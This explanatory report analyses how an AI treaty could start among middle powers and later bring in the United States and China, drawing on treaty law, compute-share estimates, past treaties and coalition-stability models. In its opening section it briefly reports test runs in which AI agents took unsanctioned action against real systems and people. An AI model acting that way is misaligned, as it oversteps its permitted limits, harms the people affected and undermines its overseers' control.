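# Conditional and staged treaties on AI: starting with some states and bringing in the United States and China later

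## What is a conditional or staged treaty, and why propose one for AI?

A conditional or staged treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is an international agreement that does not place all its duties on all states from the start. Some designs bind no state until enough have joined. Others take effect early but hold back their strictest duties until someone finds a dangerous system. Still others begin with few members and light duties and add to both over the years. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all of it, which complicates the design of these treaties.

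*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, gives three reasons for a treaty rather than separate national laws. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking that states comply will probably require several governments to cooperate. Harm from AI can cross borders. Competing states may also neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The possible harms range from AI help with cyberattacks and weapons to people losing control of AI systems, though experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some of the evidence for these risks is now fairly concrete. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two frontier developers each published accounts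 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

States first negotiate a text, adopt it and open it for signature. For most treaties among three or more parties, signing does not yet commit a state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs in the usual way signals that it intends to take further steps toward joining, but takes on no positive duties. In the meantime, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

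A state formally consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. To do this, it deposits a document with the treaty's official keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Even after a vote in parliament, the state must still deposit the document. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for a decade without breaking any rule.

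A state can also ratify a treaty years before it enters into force, which is when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. States that never signed can join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Accession usually happens after the treaty has entered into force, according to a guide to treaty terms from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, but drafters can choose when to allow it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change allowed accession from the day after it closed for signature, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows it only after entry into force. If an AI treaty starts without the United States and China, accession is the most likely way for them to join later.

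States can also leave. Many treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which may be as short as three months. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave with the consent of all the other parties. Without that consent, it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and then give at least twelve months' notice. If departures bring the membership below the minimum for entry into force, the treaty stays in force unless its text provides otherwise. This matters for a treaty with a small founding group, meaning the states whose joining brings it into force. Founders who want their duties to lapse if the United States and China never join have to write that into the treaty.

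### Two meanings of "conditional"

Writers on AI treaties use "conditional" to mean two things. One is a participation threshold, which is the number, share or list of states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force. Nearly every modern treaty among many states has one. If a treaty doesn't set one, the default rule is that all the negotiating states must consent.

The United Nations handbook gives examples of each form. To enter into force, the 1967 Protocol on refugees needed six accessions, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications or their equivalent. The 1996 test-ban treaty requires ratification by every state on a named list. Commodity agreements use market shares. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 required twelve producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the producers' votes, together with ten consumer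 governments accounting for 60 per cent of world imports. If the agreement had not entered into force by its date in February 2008, ten producers and seven consumers, with 50 per cent on each side, could bring it into force provisionally. Provisional entry into force lets the states that are ready start among themselves.

The condition for a treaty to take effect determines which states can block it. If the condition is a set number of states joining, a small island state counts as much as the United States. If it is a named list of states that must all join, every state on the list has a veto. If it is a share of something, such as population, economic output or computer chips, the states that hold most of it can block the treaty, so the drafters' choice of what to measure matters a good deal.

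"Conditional" can also refer to a risk trigger, which is a finding about AI systems that activates duties in a treaty already in force. Scholefield and Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, uses the word in this sense for a treaty under which states must pause the development of a model if public testing bodies judge its risk unacceptable. A treaty could have a risk trigger, a participation threshold, or both, but people can easily agree to one while thinking of the other. A government that ratifies a treaty with a participation threshold owes almost nothing until enough others ratify, whereas one in a treaty with a risk trigger may have to open its laboratories to inspection at once, because nobody could make the finding without inspection.

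### What grows in a staged treaty

In a staged treaty, the membership, the duties, or both grow over time. New members join through accession. The standard way to add duties is a framework convention, which sets general aims and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, usually called protocols. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, was added to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, recommend this form for AI because drafters can be exact where political will and technical knowledge allow it and vague where they do not. They recognise that such a text may stay vague permanently, and they advise negotiators to list the future protocols at the outset, with a timetable.

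Staging can leave the members of one treaty with different duties. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons has several protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. Amendments can have a similar effect, since under many treaties they bind only the parties that accept them.

States cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure before the treaty has entered into force; they have to negotiate a separate agreement. This is a problem for any AI treaty that takes years to enter into force, because AI proposals tend to contain numbers that may need updating. Most regulate models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds as low as 10²¹ FLOP in proposals for international agreements, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, which is ten thousand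 times higher. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, think regulators may have to revise them every couple of months, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. A figure in the main text of a treaty could therefore be out of date before the treaty bound anyone, which is a practical reason to let a technical body set the number and to have that body start work early.

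### Two countries and most of the frontier

A treaty without the United States and China would probably leave out most of the world's AI compute. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together received roughly 18 per cent.

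The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two, because smuggled chips don't appear in customs records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025. Chinese firms can also rent computers abroad, which a count by location would attribute to other countries. In an earlier Epoch AI count, of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The two counts measure different things, but in both the rest of the world has a small share.

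Other countries look stronger in counts of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, with 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. People compile the underlying list by hand, and a model with authors in two countries can be counted twice. A notable model may also be far from the frontier. When the writer Dror Poleg weighted Epoch AI's database of notable models by estimated training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the compute. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, the best-known developers elsewhere, both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier as of July 2026, using the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2025 California law.

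A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so one without the United States and China would be much weaker. Suppose every other government ratified a ban on training above some high level of compute. The parties would hold less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and few if any of them would have a company capable of breaking the ban. The laboratories that worried the drafters would carry on as before. The United States and China would be holdouts, meaning states that stay outside a treaty that needs them, and they could benefit from staying out. They could free ride, sharing in whatever safety the others' restraint produced without limiting their own training, and they would have fewer competitors. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that their own treaty would need both countries as parties to be effective.

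Requiring both the United States and China to ratify removes that weakness, but either government could then delay the treaty for everyone, for an unknown length of time, by not ratifying. Some researchers regard this as a reason to give up on treaties for now. In a 2024 paper discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick point to the rivalry between the powers and the difficulty of negotiating and ratifying treaties, and prefer to build on voluntary declarations and existing institutions. The analyst Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, he holds that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. If so, waiting for the United States to ratify would be useless, at least until its government changed its position.

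Delay matters more for a treaty on AI than it did for one on tropical timber. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held, capacity would be about eleven times larger after two years of waiting for ratifications.

The same arithmetic limits a threshold set by share. If drafters measured share of compute, and Epoch AI's percentages are about right, the treaty could not enter into force without the United States at any threshold above 28 per cent. The United States could bring it into force alone at any threshold up to 72 per cent. The rest of the world could start without the United States or China only if the threshold were below about 18 per cent. Just below 18 per cent, states with nearly all of the compute outside those two countries would have to join, and even at 9 per cent, states with half of it would.

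### Who joins first

Proposals differ mainly in the order in which states would join. In one option, all governments negotiate a single treaty that takes effect only after a required set of states, including the United States and China, has joined, so no state has to accept limits before its rivals do. The test-ban treaty's list of named states is an example of such a rule. The drawbacks are the delay just described and the risk that any state added to the list could block the treaty.

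Another option is for the United States and China to agree on terms first and for other states to join afterwards. PauseAI gives priority to involving these two countries, followed by the European Union. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement that the two would lead. A deal between two governments should be quicker to negotiate than one among nearly two hundred, and it would cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. But other states would have little part in writing the terms, and nothing would happen until the two rivals agreed.

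In the remaining order, the founding group includes neither the United States nor China. The treaty enters into force among its founders, who set up its institutions and keep accession open while they try to get the two powers to join through incentives or pressure. The likely founders are middle powers, meaning here states other than those two that have economic or diplomatic weight. Scholars of international relations have not agreed on a definition, and variously identify middle powers by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how their diplomats describe them. Leicht uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the two countries. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how companies deploy their models. Their definition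 includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which a list of rich economies would omit. A founding group based on this broader definition could more easily meet a threshold for entry into force that counts states. Rich economies matter more if the threshold is a share of world output.

Schwab and colleagues judge that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, though they can build the operational machinery around such treaties. A founding group would act together, so this judgment may not fully apply to it. But most of the possible founders would be accepting by treaty a kind of obligation that they have not yet written into their own law. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law, and none outside the European Union legally requires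 developers to have their models evaluated.

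## What happened when earlier treaties took effect without every major power?

International law lets a group of states start a treaty without the United States and China. Under Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, each treaty's text determines how and when it enters into force. If a state consents later, the treaty binds it from the date of its consent, unless the text provides otherwise. The clauses on ratification, entry into force and the work of the depositary (the treaty's official keeper) apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, since otherwise nobody could count the ratifications. Article 25 also allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so the founders of an AI treaty could set up a technical body early.

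Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes its assent to rights. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind outside states if it becomes customary law. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that this requires extensive and nearly uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China, so custom is unlikely to bind them against their will.

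A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this duty lasts only until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000. In May 2002, two months before the statute entered into force, it told the United Nations that it would not become a party. The United States or China could sign an AI treaty and later do the same.

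The table gives the conditions for seven treaties, in the order in which they opened for signature.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened | In force | Major powers outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 | China, France, India |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | China, India |
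| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | – |
| Mine ban (Ottawa Convention) | 40 states | December 1997 | March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 | United States |
| Rome Statute | 60 states | July 1998 | July 2002 | United States, Russia, China, India |
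| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | September 2017 | January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Counting states

The mine ban, the Rome Statute and the nuclear weapons ban needed only a set number of ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Each took between fifteen months and four years to do so, and the absence of the United States, Russia and China did not delay any of them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets an even lower threshold of five ratifications.

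A low threshold for entry into force helps a treaty take effect, but its members may have nothing to give up. The nuclear weapons ban is the extreme case. More than seventy states had joined by 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has dismantled a warhead under it. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise the weapons over time, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. A ban on frontier AI training would have much the same limitation if only states without frontier developers ratified it.

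The mine ban could change more, because many of its members did own anti-personnel mines. They have reported destroying more than 55 million from their stocks. That is a large change in behaviour, and it happened without the United States, Russia or China joining. States outside the treaty could still undo some of it, however. In November 2024 the US government agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

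Since 2025 the treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) notes that all five belong to NATO and the European Union and border Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland were expected to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026.

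The five governments gave similar reasons. Estonia cited "the deteriorated security situation" in its notice of withdrawal, published as the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). In its own notice, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland condemned Russia and Belarus by name and referred to the war in Ukraine. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in July 2025 that leaving would let the country bring anti-personnel mines back into its defences. Reuters had reported earlier that month that Finland and Lithuania were also preparing to manufacture them.

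Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland kept the mine ban for years while Russia stayed outside it. According to Lokmat Times' *Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia notify UN of withdrawal from mine ban treaty*, Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Poland in 2012. Their governments accepted the imbalance until they came to fear an attack. Members of an AI treaty might likewise tolerate a holdout's lead while it seemed mainly commercial, and leave once they saw it as a military threat. A longer notice period for withdrawal would delay their exit, but it might also discourage some states from joining.

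### A court that can reach outsiders

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which the Rome Statute created, has had much more effect on the powers that stayed out. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. As *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) explains, it has jurisdiction over member states' nationals anywhere and over anyone who commits these crimes on a member's territory. The court has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, although neither Russia nor Israel is a member. Both men deny the charges, and their governments deny that the court has jurisdiction.

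The US government objects that the court claims authority over Americans even though their country never accepted that authority. Defenders of the court answer that any state may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, and that the members have merely given this power to a court they share. Article 34 protects states from obligations they have not accepted, and the Rome Statute does not require the United States to arrest or hand over anyone. The defenders' answer seems good for an ordinary soldier or official. It is weaker for a serving head of state, whose immunity from foreign courts belongs to the state itself. Diplomats from several member states have privately suggested clarifying that part of the court's jurisdiction.

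The International Criminal Court's reach has provoked a campaign against the whole institution. On 13 July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it. *Rubio vows to 'dismantle' International Criminal Court* (Hansler, 2026) reports that senior American officials were calling member governments to ask them to withdraw and to stop funding the court. A State Department official said that countries that relied on US assistance and did not reject the court's authority would likely face more scrutiny. The appeal also went to countries that host American forces or depend on US security protection.

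The United States, which had previously sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, then imposed sanctions on the court as a whole on 9 October. These sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 and would penalise companies and people who provide services to the court. The US government says the delay gives the members time to negotiate a solution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), which argues for protecting the court, calls it an ultimatum. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that the members had already moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because US sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away.

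Americans faced little immediate danger from the court. Geo News' *Trump administration launches effort to isolate International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that the court had taken no steps to investigate US personnel in recent years. Its prosecutors opened an investigation in Afghanistan in 2020 that included possible crimes by American troops, but they have given that part low priority since 2021. The administration was acting partly to prevent future cases. Russia and China agree with it on the principle. According to Human Rights Watch, the leaders of the three countries adopted a declaration at a summit in the autumn of 2026 in which they expressed concern for state consent and the immunity of officials, and warned the court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction.

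Seven members of the International Criminal Court began to withdraw in 2026. Niger gave notice on 18 June, Burkina Faso and Mali on 24 June, Venezuela on 24 July, Chad on 27 July and Tajikistan on 20 November. Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) also lists Nauru, citing a European Union statement. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the court still had 125 members at the start of December 2026. If all seven leave and nobody joins, 118 will remain, nearly twice the number the statute needed to enter into force.

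Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, all ruled by military juntas, acted before the American campaign began, so it can't explain all of these notices. Venezuela and Chad gave notice within two weeks of Rubio's announcement, and according to *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*, both accused the court of bias. But Venezuela's National Assembly had already voted to repeal the country's ratification in December 2025, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Now is the time for Members of the National Assembly of Venezuela* (2026).

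Tajikistan did not arrest Putin when he visited in October 2025, and in March 2026 judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) ruled that it had broken its obligations. Trend's *Tajikistan notifies UN of ICC withdrawal, effective November 20, 2027* (2026) links the withdrawal to this dispute, though Libnanews cautions that neither the notice nor the official reactions to it establish the motive. Tajikistan is a military ally of Russia and hosts a Russian base, so the duty to arrest Russia's president was hard to meet.

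Hungary gave notice in June 2025 that it would leave, but the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records that it took the notice back on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have left. Members that do leave keep their obligations in proceedings that began before they left. The Philippines withdrew in 2019, but the trial of its former president Rodrigo Duterte, over killings during his campaign against drugs, still opened in The Hague on 30 November 2026.

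An AI treaty could work similarly by regulating what foreign companies do on its members' territory, for example in data centres. Its legal basis would be at least as strong as the ICC's, since states routinely regulate foreign companies operating within their borders. The founders should still expect retaliation and would need to decide in advance how to share the burden. Otherwise, the members most dependent on the United States or China would have the strongest reason to leave.

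### Kyoto and the price of a veto

The Kyoto Protocol had to meet two conditions before it could take effect. Fifty-five states had to ratify it, and the industrialised states among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The drafters wanted to stop the protocol from taking effect only among states that emitted very little. The Paris Agreement later set similar conditions for the number of ratifying states and their share of emissions.

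The United States had 36.1 per cent of the emissions that counted, and Russia 17.4 per cent. At first neither could block the protocol alone. If only Russia had stayed out, the others would still have had 82.6 per cent. Then, in March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, and the sum changed:

- Without the United States, 100 − 36.1 = 63.9 per cent remained, which was 8.9 points more than the protocol needed.
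- Without Russia as well, 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 per cent remained, and the protocol could not enter into force.

The US decision thus gave Russia a veto. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, had almost as much power. The other states could have narrowly reached the threshold without Japan, but not once Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also stayed out.

Russia gained a lot in return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. At a conference in Marrakesh in late 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the yearly credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said the Union's flexibility on trade was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, almost seven years after it opened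 for signature.

Nobody published a formal bargain, so it is uncertain how much the trade terms influenced Russia's decision. Russia had other reasons to join, including spare emission allowances it could sell. The protocol let it emit as much as in 1990, and its emissions had fallen far below that level when the Soviet economy collapsed. But the American exit had removed the largest likely buyer and lowered the allowances' value, which gave Russia a reason to ask for something else.

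Reaching the threshold did not keep every country committed to the Kyoto Protocol. Canada withdrew in 2012, and Japan and Russia declined to take new targets for the period after that year. China was a party from the start, but as a developing country it had no emissions limit, and its ratification did not count towards the 55 per cent emissions threshold.

The same thing could happen with compute. Suppose a treaty could take effect only after ratification by states with 25 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the United States stayed out. On Epoch AI's estimates, the remaining states would have 28 per cent, only 3 points more than required. China, with 10 per cent, could then block the treaty by itself, as could any other state with more than 3 per cent. China would be in Russia's position, able to ask for concessions on trade or chips in return for ratifying. Some drafters might accept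 that, since the concessions would bring in one of the two powers they most wanted. But they should test the threshold on the assumption that the largest holder stays out, because the threshold will look harmless while everyone expects that state to join.

### The test ban and its forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect. All of them had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to bind every state able to test a nuclear weapon at the same time. During the negotiations, India objected to making the treaty depend on its ratification and announced that it would not sign. The other states kept the rule and opened the treaty for signature in September 1996.

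The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force by 2025. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States, which still had not ratified.

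A long wait may also weaken the other ratifiers' duties. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, as long as its entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government that wanted to test could argue that this duty had lapsed. The Convention sets no time limit, so other states could dispute that argument.

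Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Between the treaty's opening for signature and 2025, the only states to announce nuclear explosions were India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is not the only reason, because the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing in 1990 and 1992, before it existed. But it has made cheating harder, because its signatories set up a preparatory commission that built a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The signatories of an AI treaty with a list of required states could also build its means of verification before it took effect. This would be harder, since inspecting the training of a model probably requires access to the data centre, whereas a seismometer can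 detect an explosion from another continent.

### China and France join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Major powers sometimes join late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states ratified it. China and France joined 22 years later, in March and August 1992.

The treaty's terms were easy for France and China to accept. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France had done so in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could join and keep their arsenals. They had to promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France had already declared in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, so its accession in 1992 largely made legally binding what it said it was already doing.

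But the terms had been just as easy in 1970, so they can't explain the timing. Several things changed around 1991. The Cold War ended, and inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. China was trying to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the United States was pressing it over missile exports. A conference in 1995 would decide whether to extend the treaty, and only parties could vote. In June 1991 France announced that it intended to join, and China did the same in August. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but none of them was a penalty written into the treaty.

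India, by contrast, first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states, so it could have joined only by giving up any nuclear weapons. It has never joined, and neither have Pakistan and Israel, which would also have had to disarm. The nuclear powers that did join late were allowed to keep their weapons.

An AI treaty could offer the United States and China a similar bargain by letting them keep the systems they had built before a fixed date. That might help to bring them in, but it would also formalise their lead. The nuclear precedent suggests that other members would come to resent this, because many of the states behind the 2017 nuclear weapons ban were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that thought the five recognised nuclear powers had not kept their promise to disarm. A fixed date would also work less well for AI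 than for nuclear weapons. An old warhead remains a useful deterrent for decades, but an AI developer that could keep only its existing models would soon fall behind a rival outside the treaty.

### China and India join the Montreal Protocol

Late members joined the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, more quickly. It entered into force in January 1989 without China or India. Both used little of these chemicals per person at the time, but they planned to make far more refrigerators, and that growth could eventually have cancelled out other countries' cuts. They objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but this was not enough to persuade China and India to join.

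In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing the chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if more countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The protocol also gave countries an economic reason to join, because those that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and the protocol provided for later restrictions on goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. The London changes also required members to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993.

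Both the fund and the import ban probably mattered. The ban had been in the text since 1987, but neither country joined until the fund existed, so the fund looks like the more immediate cause. But the ban was getting stricter just as the two governments were deciding, and without it they could have held out for more money. No comparable treaty lets us test the effect of the fund alone.

The founders of the Montreal Protocol also had more leverage over latecomers than middle powers would have over the United States and China. The protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and the founders included the United States, Japan and much of western Europe. Their companies made most of these chemicals and were developing the substitutes, so they could offer latecomers technology as well as money and threaten to cut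 off supplies. With AI, the latecomers would own most of the technology. Middle powers could close their markets to the United States and China, but they could hardly offer to cover their costs of changing over, and they would have few advanced models or chips to withhold.

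## When does a small founding group grow, and when does it stall?

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members had changed what a state gained by joining and lost by staying out. Economists have studied how states weigh such gains and losses since the early 1990s, mostly for environmental treaties. Because no court or police force can make a state join a treaty or keep it, they reason that a treaty lasts only if each member finds it in its own interest to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two different models that such treaties could do little to improve on what states would have done anyway, at least when many states shared the problem.

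A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). Such a treaty neither shrinks nor grows. Both conditions apply to one state's decision at a time, with the membership of the others held fixed (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*). The standard model also assumes that members jointly choose the policies that are best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the remaining members adjust their policies to suit the smaller group, and this adjustment is the only penalty for leaving.

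### One hundred equal states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple example with 100 identical states. When one state restrains itself, it loses 10 and every state, itself included, gains 3. No state would restrain itself alone, since it would end up with 3 − 10 = −7. If all 100 did, each would get 300 − 10 = 290.

If *k* states form a treaty and restrain themselves while nobody else does, each member gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*. Three members would get −1 each, so a group of three does nothing. Four would get 2 each, so four is the smallest group that acts. It is also the largest group that no member would gain by leaving.

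| States in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (too few to act) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 60 | 170 | 180 | 177 |
| 100 | 290 | – | 297 |

With five members, each gets 5. If one leaves, the other four still gain by acting, so the leaver benefits from their restraint without sharing the burden and gets 12. If one of four members leaves, the whole effort ends and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. Membership therefore settles at four, although each outsider then gets six times as much as each member. All 100 states together get 1,160, which is 4 per cent of the 29,000 they would get with full membership.

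The stable size in Barrett's model is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10/3. A larger benefit therefore makes the stable group smaller, so in this model states can cooperate widely when they have little to gain from it. If each act of restraint gave every state 6, two states would find it worth acting and a third would leave. If it gave every state only 0.2, the treaty could hold 51 members, but even full membership would be worth just 10 to each.

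This bears on the common hope that more states will join an AI treaty as the danger becomes plainer. In the linear model, when the benefit from restraint rises, a few alarmed states can act on their own, and the rest can rely on them to do so. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) studies the climate version of this problem, where emissions warm the planet and the warming changes which coalitions are stable. A founding group that looks stable when a treaty opens for signature may not be stable five years later.

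Letting states choose how much to restrain themselves does not help much. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reproduces an example of Barrett's with ten identical countries, in which cutting pollution becomes more expensive the more a country cuts. With no agreement, each country gets 3,800. With three members, each member gets 4,600. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members and captures about 12 per cent of the possible improvement. When a country leaves, the others cut less. But if many countries share the problem, losing one makes the others only slightly worse off, so they have reason to cut only slightly less, and this does little harm to the country that left.

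Real states are unequal, and in some models that changes who joins first. In the model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country wants to be in the coalition only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. Three countries of 10 million people each would pass this test. A country of 100 million would then want to join them, but once it did, each of the three would have partners totalling 120 million people, well over its limit of 20 million. They would want to leave because the large country gains more from deeper emissions cuts than they do. This is a problem for a plan in which middle powers begin and the largest states follow, though the analogy is loose, because a large AI power could also lose its lead by joining.

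All of these models assume that members keep their promises. Barrett defends this by pointing out that a cheating member can do no worse than behave like a state that has left, so a penalty large enough to deter leaving also deters cheating. That works if states can see what the others do, which for AI would require good verification. Without it, a state could stay in the treaty, train a forbidden model in secret and suffer no penalty.

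### Setting the threshold at sixty

A participation threshold raises the penalty for staying out. Suppose the treaty can take effect only with 60 members, and exactly 60 states are ready to ratify. Each is pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether the treaty takes effect. A state that ratifies gets 180 − 10 = 170. If it refuses, the treaty fails and it gets nothing, so it ratifies. The 40 outsiders get 180 each and have no reason to join, because a sixty-first member would get only 173.

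On these numbers, every state in the world is far better off with a threshold of 60 than with a treaty of four. A threshold of 100 would be better still, with 290 for every state, but it would let any single state veto the treaty, and in practice one would probably have a reason to do so.

But the sixty are pivotal only until the treaty takes effect. A treaty normally survives departures, so a member could ratify, wait until then, and leave with 177, unless the text made the treaty lapse if membership fell below 60.

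A deeper objection is that if only 59 states ratify, they could sign a new treaty with a lower threshold and go ahead. Each would then get 177 − 10 = 167, whereas under the clause they would do nothing and get nothing. The sixtieth state can foresee this and stays out, because it gets 170 by ratifying and 177 if the others go ahead without it. The same reasoning applies to the fifty-ninth state, the fifty-eighth and so on, until only four are left. The argument stops there because three states would lose by going ahead.

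Barrett builds this objection into his theory. He argues that diplomats who can meet and talk will drop a threat if all the states responsible for carrying it out would prefer to, so his theory rules out such threats. In the example, only a threshold of four passes that test. He also notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their thresholds require, and infers that in most treaties the clause may serve to coordinate states rather than deter free riding. With the clause, a government that is willing to act if enough others do can ratify without fear of being bound nearly alone.

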